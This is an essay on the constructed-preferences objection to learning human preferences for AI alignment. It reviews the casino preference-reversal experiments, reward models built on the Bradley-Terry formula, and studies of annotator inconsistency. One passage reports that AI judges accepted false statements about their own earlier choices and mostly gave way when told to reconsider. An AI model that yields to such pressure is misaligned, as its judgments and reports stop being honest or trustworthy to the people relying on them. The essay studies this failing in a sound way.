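# The constructed-preferences objection to learning human preferences in AI alignment

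## The finding that people construct preferences when asked

A common way to align AI systems, or get them to act as people want, is to treat each person's preferences as already existing and have the system learn them from choices and ratings. The constructed-preferences objection is a criticism of this approach. Since the 1970s, psychologists of decision making have found that people often form a preference only when someone asks for one, and that the way of asking affects the preference they form.

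A preference is a ranking of options by how good they are for a person, or by how good that person judges them to be. People can express a preference through a choice, a rating, a price or a considered judgment. Mellers, Ordóñez and Birnbaum (1992) give the two tests that researchers use most often. Someone prefers A to B if she chooses A when she could have either, or if she sets a higher selling price on A. Economists call a preference "revealed" when they infer it from a person's choices, assuming it existed before the person chose.

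Suppose the ordering is complete (for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C). Then, with some technical provisos, an economist can give every option a number, its utility, with higher numbers for preferred options, and describe her as choosing the option with the most utility. For gambles, the number is expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. A reward model likewise gives each output of an AI system a single number during training.

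This works only if the ordering stays the same when the question changes in ways that should not matter. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995), a review of the psychological research, divides this requirement in two. Description invariance means that the ordering does not depend on how someone describes the options, so a patient should give the same answer whether the surgeon quotes 90% survival or 10% mortality. Procedure invariance means that the ordering does not depend on the method of elicitation (the procedure for getting a person to express a preference), as long as the methods are equivalent. Weight meets this second condition, because the same stone comes out heavier whether we compare two stones on a pan balance or weigh each on a scale.

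### Two bets in a Las Vegas casino

In 1968 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people gave most weight to the chances of winning and losing when they rated gambles for attractiveness or chose between them, but to the sums of money when they named buying or selling prices. If so, it should be possible to design a pair of bets such that a person would choose one but put a higher price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) found this pattern in three experiments, reported in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*.

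The earlier participants were college students, and people might do better with real money at stake in a place where they were used to gambling. To test this, Lichtenstein and Slovic took the experiment to the balcony of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972; journal version 1973) describes the game. A professional dealer ran it with a computer screen and a roulette wheel. Players bought 250 chips with their own money, mostly at five cents a chip. A full game took one to four hours, and the 44 people who finished at least one included seven Las Vegas dealers, a sheep rancher and an Air Force pilot.

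In the first half, players chose between bets shown in pairs and then played the ones they had chosen. One of the pairs was this:

- The safe bet: an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24.
- The long shot: a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. The safe bet's average is 11/12 × 12 − 1/12 × 24 = 11 − 2 = 9, and the long shot's is 2/12 × 79 − 10/12 × 5 ≈ 13.2 − 4.2 = 9.

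In the second half, the screen showed each bet alone. The dealer told the player that she owned the bet and asked for the smallest number of chips she would take for it. He then spun the wheel to generate a counter-offer. If the counter-offer was at least as high as her price, she sold the bet for the counter-offer; otherwise she had to play it. Her best strategy was to state an honest price, because the price determined only whether she sold, and exaggerating it could only lead her to play bets she would rather have sold.

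Players chose the two bets in this pair about equally often. But according to Slovic, they set a higher selling price on the long shot about 88% of the time, and 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet did so. This is a preference reversal, in which people prefer A to B when asked one way and B to A when asked in an equivalent way. The pattern held across all the favourable pairs. Lichtenstein and Slovic counted 229 choices of the safer bet, and in 185 of those cases (81%) the same player priced the riskier one higher. The opposite combination, choosing the riskier bet and pricing the safer one higher, occurred in only 25 of 255 cases.

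A person who sticks to both answers can lose money without limit. Suppose a player, Ruth, chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at 8 chips and the long shot at 14. Under the game's rules, her price for a bet is the number of chips she considers equal in value to it, so she should be willing to buy the long shot for 14. The dealer sells it to her, then offers to swap it for the safe bet, which she prefers, and she agrees. Finally, he buys the safe bet from her for 8. Ruth again has no bet, but she has 6 fewer chips. The dealer can repeat this cycle, which economists call a money pump.

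Lichtenstein once showed a participant how his inconsistent preferences could lose him points. The student had three times chosen a near-certain bet, with a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points, over a long shot, with an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600. But he had priced the near-certain bet at 400 points and the long shot, on his last try, at 550. In the transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, she sells him the long shot for 550 points, trades him the near-certain bet for it, and buys that bet back for 401, which leaves him 149 points down. He sees what is happening at once and laughs about it, but he objects to every way of making his answers consistent. He thinks selling the long shot for 399 would be wrong, because it is worth more than that to him, and he would not be happier playing it either.

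### Economists try to remove the effect

Economists had more to lose from this finding than psychologists did, because if people's choices and prices order the same options differently, a utility number has no single ordering to represent. In 1979 two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, ran a series of experiments that were, in a line Slovic quotes, "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". The reversals persisted even though Grether and Plott had drawn up thirteen criticisms and possible artifacts to address. They strengthened the money incentives, controlled for income and question order, let people declare themselves indifferent, and checked whether participants were setting prices as if they were haggling. They also had economists run the sessions, in case participants behaved differently around psychologists.

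Other economists tried stronger incentives. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel (1982) raised the payoffs and still found a substantial share of reversals. Reilly (1982) put the cash on the desk in front of each participant and made the possible losses larger. His rate was somewhat lower than Grether and Plott's, but he too conceded that the effect persisted. Only market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency eliminated the effect.

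That left open what kind of failure a reversal is. Ruth's answers, taken together with procedure invariance, produce a circle. If prices and choices agree, then 8 chips are exactly as good to her as the safe bet, and 14 chips exactly as good as the long shot. Writing ~ for "as good as" and ≻ for "better than":

8 chips ~ safe bet ≻ long shot ~ 14 chips ≻ 8 chips.

Her prices and choices together imply that 8 chips are better than 8 chips. This is a contradiction, so either her preferences are circular (intransitive), or her prices and choices do not measure the same thing, or both.

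In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found a way to tell. They chose a sum of cash between the two prices a person had given and asked her to choose between that sum and each bet. For Ruth, 10 chips would do. Her two extra choices have four possible outcomes.

| The long shot or 10 chips? | The safe bet or 10 chips? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 10 chips | Her preferences are intransitive |
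| 10 chips | 10 chips | She overpriced the long shot |
| Long shot | Safe bet | She underpriced the safe bet |
| 10 chips | Safe bet | She overpriced one and underpriced the other |

If a participant asks 14 chips for the long shot but then chooses 10 chips over it, her price is inconsistent with her choice. Nearly two-thirds of the reversals in the experiment came from overpricing the long shot in this way. Only 10% of reversals were intransitive, and the other 90% were failures of procedure invariance. On this evidence, people's choices are mostly consistent with one another, and inconsistencies arise mainly when an investigator changes the format of the question.

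The term "overpricing" is slightly misleading. It means that the price was higher than the choices would suggest. As Slovic points out, it does not imply that the choice shows the person's true preference and only the price is wrong.

### Why choosing and pricing come apart

One cause is scale compatibility, in which people give a feature of an option more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. Someone pricing a bet in chips starts from the 79 chips she could win and adjusts downward for the poor odds, but she tends to stop too soon, so her price is too high. The 79 doesn't get this extra weight when she simply chooses between two bets.

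If this is right, reversals should be less common when the prizes are not money, since a price in dollars no longer matches them. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky (1990) tested this with prizes such as a week's pass to all the cinemas in town or dinner for two at a good restaurant. Reversals fell from 41% with money prizes to 24% with these. That is a large drop, but matching units cannot explain the many reversals that remained.

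Half of the bets in the casino game were unfavourable, mirror images of the good ones, and players had to say what they would pay to avoid them. If people price a bet by starting from the largest sum at stake, they should start from the big loss in the riskier bad bet and offer too much to avoid it. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that in 76% of the cases where players chose the riskier of two bad bets, they also offered more to avoid it than to avoid the safer one. This rules out two other explanations, that players inflate their prices in the hope of a bargain or that they ask a lot because they enjoy playing. Either habit would have made reversals among the bad bets less likely.

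The effect also occurs without gambles. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. When asked to choose, 74% took the earlier payment. When asked for the smallest immediate sum they would accept in exchange for each payment, 75% gave a higher figure for the later one.

The other main cause, prominence, affects choices. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) described two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. When people chose between the two, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers imply which programme they would choose. For example, the programme that saved more lives cost $55 million in the full version. If that figure is missing and someone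 writes in $40 million, she finds the two programmes equally attractive at that cost, so at $55 million she should prefer the cheaper one. Only 4% of the choices inferred this way favoured the programme that saved more lives.

Tversky and his colleagues proposed that people look for a reason when they have to choose. "It saves more lives" is a reason that is easy to find and to defend to others, and a person who has it can stop thinking about the cost. Filling in a missing figure forces her to trade lives against dollars, so she gives the dollars much more weight. The same tendency helps explain the bets, if people treat the chance of winning as the most important feature when they choose.

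Prominence means that researchers can't avoid the problem simply by measuring preferences through choices instead of prices, because choosing also gives extra weight to some features. In another experiment that Slovic reviews, 41% of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer. It is not obvious which answer an investigator should discard.

### What it means to construct a preference

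Slovic concluded that people often construct their preferences when asked about them, rather than merely revealing them. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while deciding or answering, and that the question, the options and the setting help shape. The person has no master list of preferences to consult, so she puts together an answer using whatever methods suit the task. She might start from a salient number and adjust it, rely on the most important feature, or ignore differences that look minor.

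In 1990, Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler illustrated three views of people's values with a story about three baseball umpires. The first umpire says he calls pitches as he sees them. On this view, values exist, like body temperature, and people report them as well as they can, perhaps with some bias. The second says he calls them as they are, which represents the view that people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them," which represents the view that people construct their values when asked. Tversky and Thaler judged the research most compatible with the third view.

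The word "often" matters in the conclusion. Slovic applied the conclusion to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as gambles, jobs, careers, homes, cars, surgical treatments and environments. Someone who has taken her coffee black for thirty years can presumably say so however she is asked. But the casino bets were new to everyone who played them, and hardly anyone has a price for clean air already in mind.

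Within those limits, the idea has held up. *The Construction of Preference* (2006), edited by Lichtenstein and Slovic, collects work on it from law, marketing, philosophy and environmental policy as well as psychology and economics. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler and Imas, 2025), an updated edition of Thaler's columns on economic anomalies, keeps the chapter on preference reversals that he wrote with Tversky. Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015) reran the preference reversal experiment in *Preference Reversals* and got the standard pattern, whereas a number of other well-known results in psychology have failed to replicate since Thaler's original columns appeared.

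People confuse preference construction with several other causes of inconsistent answers. The example of Ruth, who chose the safe bet and then priced the long shot higher, can help distinguish them.

She might have a settled ordering, say with the safe bet on top, and have made a random error, such as misreading a bet or misjudging a number. If she were asked often enough, such errors should average out, whichever way the question was put. They should also run in both directions at roughly similar rates, but in the casino the rates were 81% one way and 10% the other. Lichtenstein's student priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550 points, so his prices were noisy, but every one was at least 100 points above the 400 he put on the near-certain win, which he chose every time.

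People's preferences do change, and a system that learned them last year may be out of date, but a change of mind alone does not seem to explain why Ruth's choices and prices disagree. If she had only grown bolder between choosing and pricing, the two would agree whenever she did both in the same mood, and she would favour the long shot in a second round of choices late in the evening. The student, questioned after he had given all his prices, still said he would take the near-certain win every time.

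Perhaps Ruth has no preference between the two bets. She might find them equally good, or she might be unable to rank them at all, even as equal, which philosophers call incompleteness. But people in these experiments did not choose at random, as either explanation might lead one to expect. In a 1975 study, Slovic had participants adjust pairs of options until they found the two equally attractive. The options included baseball players with different batting averages and home-run totals, and typists who differed in speed and accuracy. When participants later chose between the options they had made equal, they tended to take the one that was better on the more important feature. Ruth's preferences could still be both incomplete and constructed. She may have had no ranking of the bets before she sat down, and then formed a definite but different one each time the dealer asked.

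The remaining possibility is bias around a true preference, which is much harder to rule out. On this account, Ruth really does prefer the safe bet, but being asked for a price makes her state too high a price for the long shot. An investigator who knew the size of this error could subtract it and recover her preference. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues explain their own results in a similar way. They suggest that people evaluate bets with some noise, and that pricing adds a systematic excess for long shots. They also found that people took longer over the choices that went with reversals, which fits with those choices being close calls.

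Reversals alone cannot decide between this account and construction. They show that procedure invariance fails for options of this kind, but it is a further inference that no preference lay beneath the answers. A defender of the bias account still needs a reason for saying which answer is biased, and prominence makes it difficult to treat choice as the unbiased one by default. She can reply that both formats distort a true ordering, but she would then have to find that ordering some other way, and any other way of asking Ruth is another elicitation with its own effects. The student did lean towards blaming his 550 and said he would look at it again first, but he could not find a lower number that he believed in.

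## How AI training data depend on the way people are asked

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the main ways developers use people's stated preferences to train chatbots. A developer pays or asks people, called annotators, to read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer fits a reward model to these judgments, so that preferred responses get higher scores, and then trains the chatbot to write responses that score well. Like the casino players' choices and prices, each judgment is an answer to a question asked in a particular way, and asking differently might have produced a different ordering.

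### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the model gives responses A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the chance that an annotator chooses A is a logistic function of the difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score does not change these chances.

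During training, the developer's software takes each pair, works out the probability that the formula assigns to the response the annotator chose, and adjusts the scores to raise that probability. Suppose a share p of annotators choose A. The best fit is the one at which the formula returns exactly p, which happens when

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose response A is short and accurate, while response B is longer and warmer. When annotators compare the two directly, 60% choose A, so the fitted gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = +0.41. When they rate each response separately, B gets the higher rating 60% of the time, so the fitted gap is −0.41. If a developer pools equal amounts of both kinds of data, A wins half the time and the fitted gap is zero. This would imply that people are indifferent between the two responses, which neither procedure showed.

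Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps ratings as supplementary data. This convention avoids the pooling problem, but it isn't evidence that comparisons are more accurate. Comparison formats also differ. Anthropic's early annotators used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so even someone with no preference had to lean one way, and that answer became a training label. The public site Chatbot Arena let people declare a tie instead.

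### Ratings against comparisons

For *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both ratings and comparisons for 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot of the time. Crowdworkers either rated single responses from 1 to 7 or compared two responses, with "equal" as an option. The researchers combined three workers' answers for each verdict and checked whether the ratings implied the same verdict as the comparisons.

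| Ratings and comparisons | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The paper's main finding is that the two formats disagree about 60% of the time. (For humans, the introduction gives 58% but the table gives 59.4%; the table's figure for the AI annotator, GPT-3.5-Turbo, is 58%.) In most of these disagreements, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and only 14.2% of all pairs were strict reversals. That is still a lot, because where both formats produced a winner, they produced opposite winners about a third of the time. If ratings and comparisons had been unrelated, each format's totals would have led to opposite winners in about 20% of pairs.

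Thirteen people did the ratings and a different thirteen did the comparisons, however, so these were not reversals within one person, and some of the conflict must be ordinary disagreement between people. Even among those doing comparisons, one worker's answer matched the verdict of three others only 63% of the time, with half credit for some ties. The conflicts also have no clear direction, unlike the reversals in the casino. In the explanations that Bansal and colleagues collected for one pair, the raters rewarded a dense response while the people comparing cared more about accuracy. For another pair, the people comparing liked the dense response and the raters marked it down.

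The format in which people judged responses also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses to new prompts. People judged the picks against responses from an older OpenAI model. When they compared responses side by side, the comparison-trained reward model raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the ratings-trained one raised it by 5.3. When they rated responses separately, the comparison-trained model raised it by 4.3 points and the ratings-trained one by 5. A developer would therefore see a clear advantage for comparison data only in the side-by-side test.

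AI judges, which developers now often use in place of annotators, show a similar conflict. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3.1-70B's scores and comparisons conflicted in 23% of pairs, again including pairs where one method gave a tie and the other a winner. They attribute this to the coarse scoring scale. If a judge's estimates for two responses are 3.6 and 4.4, a five-point scale records both as 4, though the judge would still pick the second in a direct comparison. When they used a 100-point scale and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each, conflicts fell to 15% of pairs. Coarse scoring, rather than constructed preferences, therefore seems to explain about a third of the conflicts, and it probably explains some of the ties in the human data too.

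### When the same annotator answers twice

Testing whether a person's answers are stable requires them to judge the same thing twice, and most training datasets contain few such repeats. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, compared the scores that the same annotator gave to similar prompts in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies on a scale up to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The paper counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

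Neither figure is a good estimate of how often preferences are unstable. In 70 of the 136 PRISM pairs, the prompt was the same but the chatbot's replies were different, so an annotator may have had good reason to score them differently. The paper's appendix also gives a rate of 55% for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, from a much larger pool of pairs. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. By the appendix's criteria, 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies" are cases where an annotator agreed with the researchers about which prompt was more harmful.

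The three remaining pairs are more useful because the researchers considered the prompts in each pair to be the same request in different words. An annotator's two scores still differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some people might reasonably find one wording more sinister. But a settled view of harm probably would not put these two requests at opposite ends of the scale.

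Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the inconsistent pairs in the PRISM dataset to 44 in which one person had scored an identical reply from the same model twice. They sorted these pairs into four kinds.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A noncommittal reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
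| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection can be good, scored 63 and 85 |

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but replies anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The term comes from research on public opinion, where the political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Constructed preferences, by contrast, respond to real considerations. An annotator could see the reply about Kanye West as balanced or evasive, and her score may depend on which thought occurs to her first. Her answer still gives a developer some information about what she cares about, whereas a non-attitude gives none.

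It is doubtful that anyone can reliably tell non-attitudes from constructed preferences using scores alone. The researchers sorted the cases themselves, and they called a case a non-attitude largely because they could think of no reason to care about the reply. All 18 inconsistencies over greetings and similar exchanges were classed as non-attitudes. The researchers take this as support for their scheme, but the content of the exchange was one of their sorting criteria. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could look identical. Because they examined only inconsistent answers, the 44 cases cannot show how common either is.

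Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the more inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They use "inconsistent" in a different sense, for annotators whose scores varied a lot across prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, compared with random selections of their own scores. The scores of someone who carefully separates mild requests about self-harm from severe ones could also vary a lot. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, so filtering favours stricter annotators, whether or not their preferences are more stable. The researchers did not show that filtering improves a reward model, and they call this an open question.

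### Choices swapped after the fact

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted a psychology experiment on choice blindness. In the original 2005 study, people chose between photographs of faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped some of their choices before asking for reasons. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Wu asked 50 online annotators to compare 20 pairs of chatbot responses each. After four of the comparisons, Wu showed them the response they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked them to justify the choice. The annotators objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so they either missed or didn't mention the other 91%.

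This shows that people monitor their choices poorly, not that they construct them. The swap came after the website had recorded the original answer, and a reward model would ordinarily learn from that answer. The experiment didn't test whether a different question would have changed it. Someone with a firm preference could still miss the swap if she trusted the page or had stopped thinking about the pair. Of the justifications, 34.5% matched the content of the response the annotator had originally chosen, and 21% matched the substitute. Most of the others were too vague to match either.

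The result bears on construction indirectly, because if people readily give reasons for a response they rejected, a fluent justification is weak evidence that they had a preference before anyone asked. Wu also cites an earlier experiment in which swapped faces influenced people's later choices. That is more direct evidence of construction, but Wu's annotators never chose again between the same responses. His page also showed only one response when annotators gave their reasons, while professional annotation tools often keep both in view.

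Wu then tried something similar on fifteen AI judges, all from 2024 or 2025. After each model had made a choice and given reasons, he calmly told it that it had preferred the other response. Nine of the models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. But the error was easy to catch because their earlier reasons were still in the conversation. When Wu had the models first give only a verdict, without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four of them, and in DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. In another condition, he described the choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and the model should reconsider, and the median acceptance rate across thirteen models was 91%. The data would therefore still depend on context if models like these replaced annotators.

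### Noise, inattention and richer models

A defender of RLHF can accept most of this and call it noise, because annotators' mistakes in both directions cancel out if there are enough labels. Suppose 90% of annotators choose A, which gives a gap of 2.20 under the Bradley-Terry formula. If someone flips a random tenth of the labels, A wins 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time and the gap falls to 1.52. With 30% flipped, A wins 66% of the time and the gap is 0.66. The gap shrinks as more labels are flipped, but A stays ahead until half of them are.

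Wu found much the same when he trained small reward models on a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 comparisons with some of the labels flipped at random. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on unaltered test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, and flipping 30% lowered it by 4.5. The average gap in scores was more sensitive, halving when about 16% of labels were flipped for one model and 33% for the other. Accuracy is the figure a developer is most likely to check, but it drops little as the signal weakens. Wu flipped these labels himself, so his 91% is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong in real datasets.

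In the worked example, the way of asking moved A from 60% to 40%, so collecting more labels in either format would only make the developer more confident of that format's answer. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) shows both random variation and variation with wording in two small OpenAI models, which judged 29 closely matched pairs 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority for that pair, and the majority over 11 repeats matched the majority over 50 repeats 95% of the time. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested, though this test used only ten questions and some of the changes may be noise. Repeating a question under one wording cannot correct for the effect of that wording, however many times it is repeated.

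The PluriHarms annotators' scores show the same contrast. For two versions of a question about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the differences nearly cancelled out, leaving averages of 48 and 49. For the reactor prompts, 24% gave scores that far apart, and the averages differed by 15 points (80 and 65).

Such conflicts may be mostly confined to options that are nearly equal. Bansal and colleagues found that pairs with conflicting verdicts had closer ratings than pairs with matching verdicts. These conflicts should do little harm if the aim is to rank whole AI systems, since the easy comparisons can settle most of the ranking. According to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), the comparisons that contribute most to AI judges' measured inconsistency are often the ones that matter least for recovering a ranking. The case that a developer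 loses little by training on either answer is weaker, because Wu found that flipping the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping the clearest 30% left it largely intact.

Inattention is a simpler explanation, and for some of the data I would expect it to be right.

A crowdworker who barely reads a greeting can score it 10 one day and 100 the next without constructing a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, and that demographic and psychological traits hardly predict who will be inconsistent. This suggests that a few bad annotators are not the cause, but careful people also lose concentration, especially over dull items, and 18 of the 44 repeated cases were greetings or similar exchanges. Inattention is a weaker explanation for the reactor prompts, where the average score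 moved by 15 points. People who were skimming may have reacted to a word like "alarms", but then the wording still shaped their answers, as one would expect if preferences are constructed.

The most technical reply is to build a richer noise model, with extra terms for each annotator, item or way of asking. In the worked example, a developer could add one term for comparisons and another for ratings:

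gap + comparison effect = +0.41

gap + rating effect = −0.41

The true gap, the comparison effect and the rating effect are three unknowns, and there are only two equations. A true gap of zero with effects of +0.41 and −0.41 fits the data perfectly, and so does a true gap of +0.41 with no comparison effect and a rating effect of −0.82. The developer therefore has to decide in advance which format to trust, or assume that the two biases cancel. Ghafouri and colleagues add that using a single noise model blurs the difference between answers that contain no information about values and answers that are informative only for a given wording.

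Researchers can get around this problem if they already know what people are trying to achieve. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues taught participants a driving game with fixed scoring: minus 1 for each move, plus 1 for a coin and plus 50 for reaching the destination. Participants then chose between short stretches of driving. Suppose one car collects a coin while driving away from the destination, and another heads straight for the destination but has not yet arrived. The first has earned more points so far, but the second is being driven better, so a participant's choice depends on whether she judges by the points earned or by the quality of the decisions.

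The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the task. In one experiment, with about 40 people per group, they displayed either the points earned or a measure of how far each stretch fell short of the best possible driving. Choices shifted significantly towards whichever measure was displayed, even though the researchers did not tell anyone to use it. Training people to use one of the two measures, with ten people per group, also shifted choices towards that measure. Changing only the question had smaller effects, though each group had just nine people. Compared with "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted choices significantly towards points earned, but "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect.

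The random assignment makes this the clearest evidence here that the interface itself changes the preferences people express. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues nonetheless hold that the participants' underlying reward function stays fixed and only its expression changes, which is plausible for people who have just learned a scoring system. They recommend designing interfaces and training so that annotators choose in the way the learning algorithm assumes. In most of their experiments this produced reward functions that led to better driving, which they could check against the game's scoring. A developer has no such scoring system for a noncommittal reply about Kanye West. If she trains annotators to judge it consistently, she cannot tell from their answers whether she has measured a preference more accurately or given them one.

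## The argument against preferences as a target for AI

If annotators' answers depend on the question, a developer can look for better questions. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, make a more basic criticism. They argue that preferences, however well a developer measures them, are the wrong thing for a general AI system to conform to. They call the opposing approach "preferentist", because it treats preferences as the basic material of human values, rationality and alignment, and they divide it into four theses:

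- People act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by this standard.
- Aligning a system with one person means making it satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
- Aligning a system with many people means making it satisfy their combined preferences.

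Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think most alignment methods assume at least two of these. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces both RLHF and direct preference optimisation to the economic theory of revealed preference. Direct preference optimisation trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, so dropping the reward model does not avoid the criticism.

Much of their paper does not depend on construction. For example, they argue that rational agents need not maximise expected utility, and that no AI developer has the incentives to build a system that serves everyone's combined preferences. Construction comes up in two places. In Section 2.3, their criticism of the first thesis, they point out that a preference is only an ordering and contains no information about why someone ranks one option above another. People work out their preferences from reasons and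 values, so a system that learns only the ordering is unlikely to extend it to new options in ways they would endorse. In Section 4.2, their criticism of the third thesis, they add that preferences change over time and depend on other people's preferences and norms.

### The argument in steps

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a broad review, and they do not set out a numbered argument. The following reconstruction combines their points with the psychological evidence:

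1. Aligning an AI system with a person's preferences requires an ordering that holds across equivalent ways of asking and extends to new cases.
2. People often build their preferences on the spot.
3. Preferences built in this way reflect the setting as well as the person.
4. Nothing in the data shows which setting's answer should count.
5. Therefore, these preferences are not a stable target for AI systems of broad scope.

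Training does not strictly require the ordering in premise 1, since the software will fit scores even to conflicting ratings and comparisons. But without that ordering, a developer would have no reason to trust the scores for the many responses that no annotator has seen.

The requirement is easier to meet for narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that learning a reward function can be appropriate when people know how to make the trade-offs. Someone buying groceries can usually weigh quality against cost, and someone who wants help with maths homework can weigh correctness against length. A poorly learned reward function also does limited damage if the system does nothing else. The conclusion therefore covers only systems of broad scope, such as a general assistant that might help the same person with her homework, her divorce and her politics.

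Premise 2 includes the word "often" because it is not true of every label. Ghafouri and colleagues think that many RLHF judgments probably rest on stable preferences, especially where one response is clearly better. They expect annotators to construct preferences more often when judging political neutrality, emotional support or controversial advice. Developers increasingly ask for judgments of this kind, which are also the ones they would find hardest to make without help.

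### When the setting is informative

Preferences can depend on the setting for good reasons. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, argue that people often confuse constructed preferences with incoherent ones. Rationality does not require anyone to have a utility for every option in advance, and the way someone asks a question often conveys information. A surgeon who quotes the survival rate instead of the mortality rate suggests that the treatment does well compared with the alternatives. Speakers tend to choose their words this way, and listeners draw the inference. In a 2017 study that McKenzie and colleagues review, blocking such inferences weakened the framing effect.

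Another of their examples resembles the difference between ratings and comparisons in AI training data. In a 1996 experiment, the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people to set salaries for two programmers. In the version McKenzie and colleagues give, one programmer has a grade average of 3.8 and has written 10 programs in a made-up language, while the other has an average of 3.1 and has written 70. People who saw one programmer at a time offered more to the one with better grades, but people who saw both offered more to the one with more experience. This preference reversal makes sense, because people can't tell whether 10 programs is a lot until they see that the other programmer has written 70.

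An annotator who rates a response alone may not realise how much it leaves out. Some conflicts between ratings and comparisons may therefore come from what annotators learn by seeing the second response. In those cases the comparison is better informed, so a developer has a reason to prefer it.

This can't explain the casino results. The players saw all the chances and payoffs whether they were choosing or pricing, and being asked for a price gave them no new information about a bet. McKenzie and colleagues propose separating the two cases by checking whether the change in preference matches a reasonable change in belief. Premise 3 supports the objection only when the setting changes people's preferences without giving them relevant information.

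Asking about a preference can also have a lasting effect on it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes eliciting a preference as an intervention in how it forms. It cites research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it and the rejected option less, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Someone who asks again might then find a stable preference that the first round of questions helped create.

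### Which answer should count

Premise 4 generalises the problem with noise models, which could not separate a true preference from the effects of the format. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite an extreme version of this problem from Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018). Even a system that favours simple explanations of human behaviour cannot rule out that people are trying to satisfy their preferences as little as possible. We reject this explanation because of what we already believe about people, and the system would need a similar assumption to do the same.

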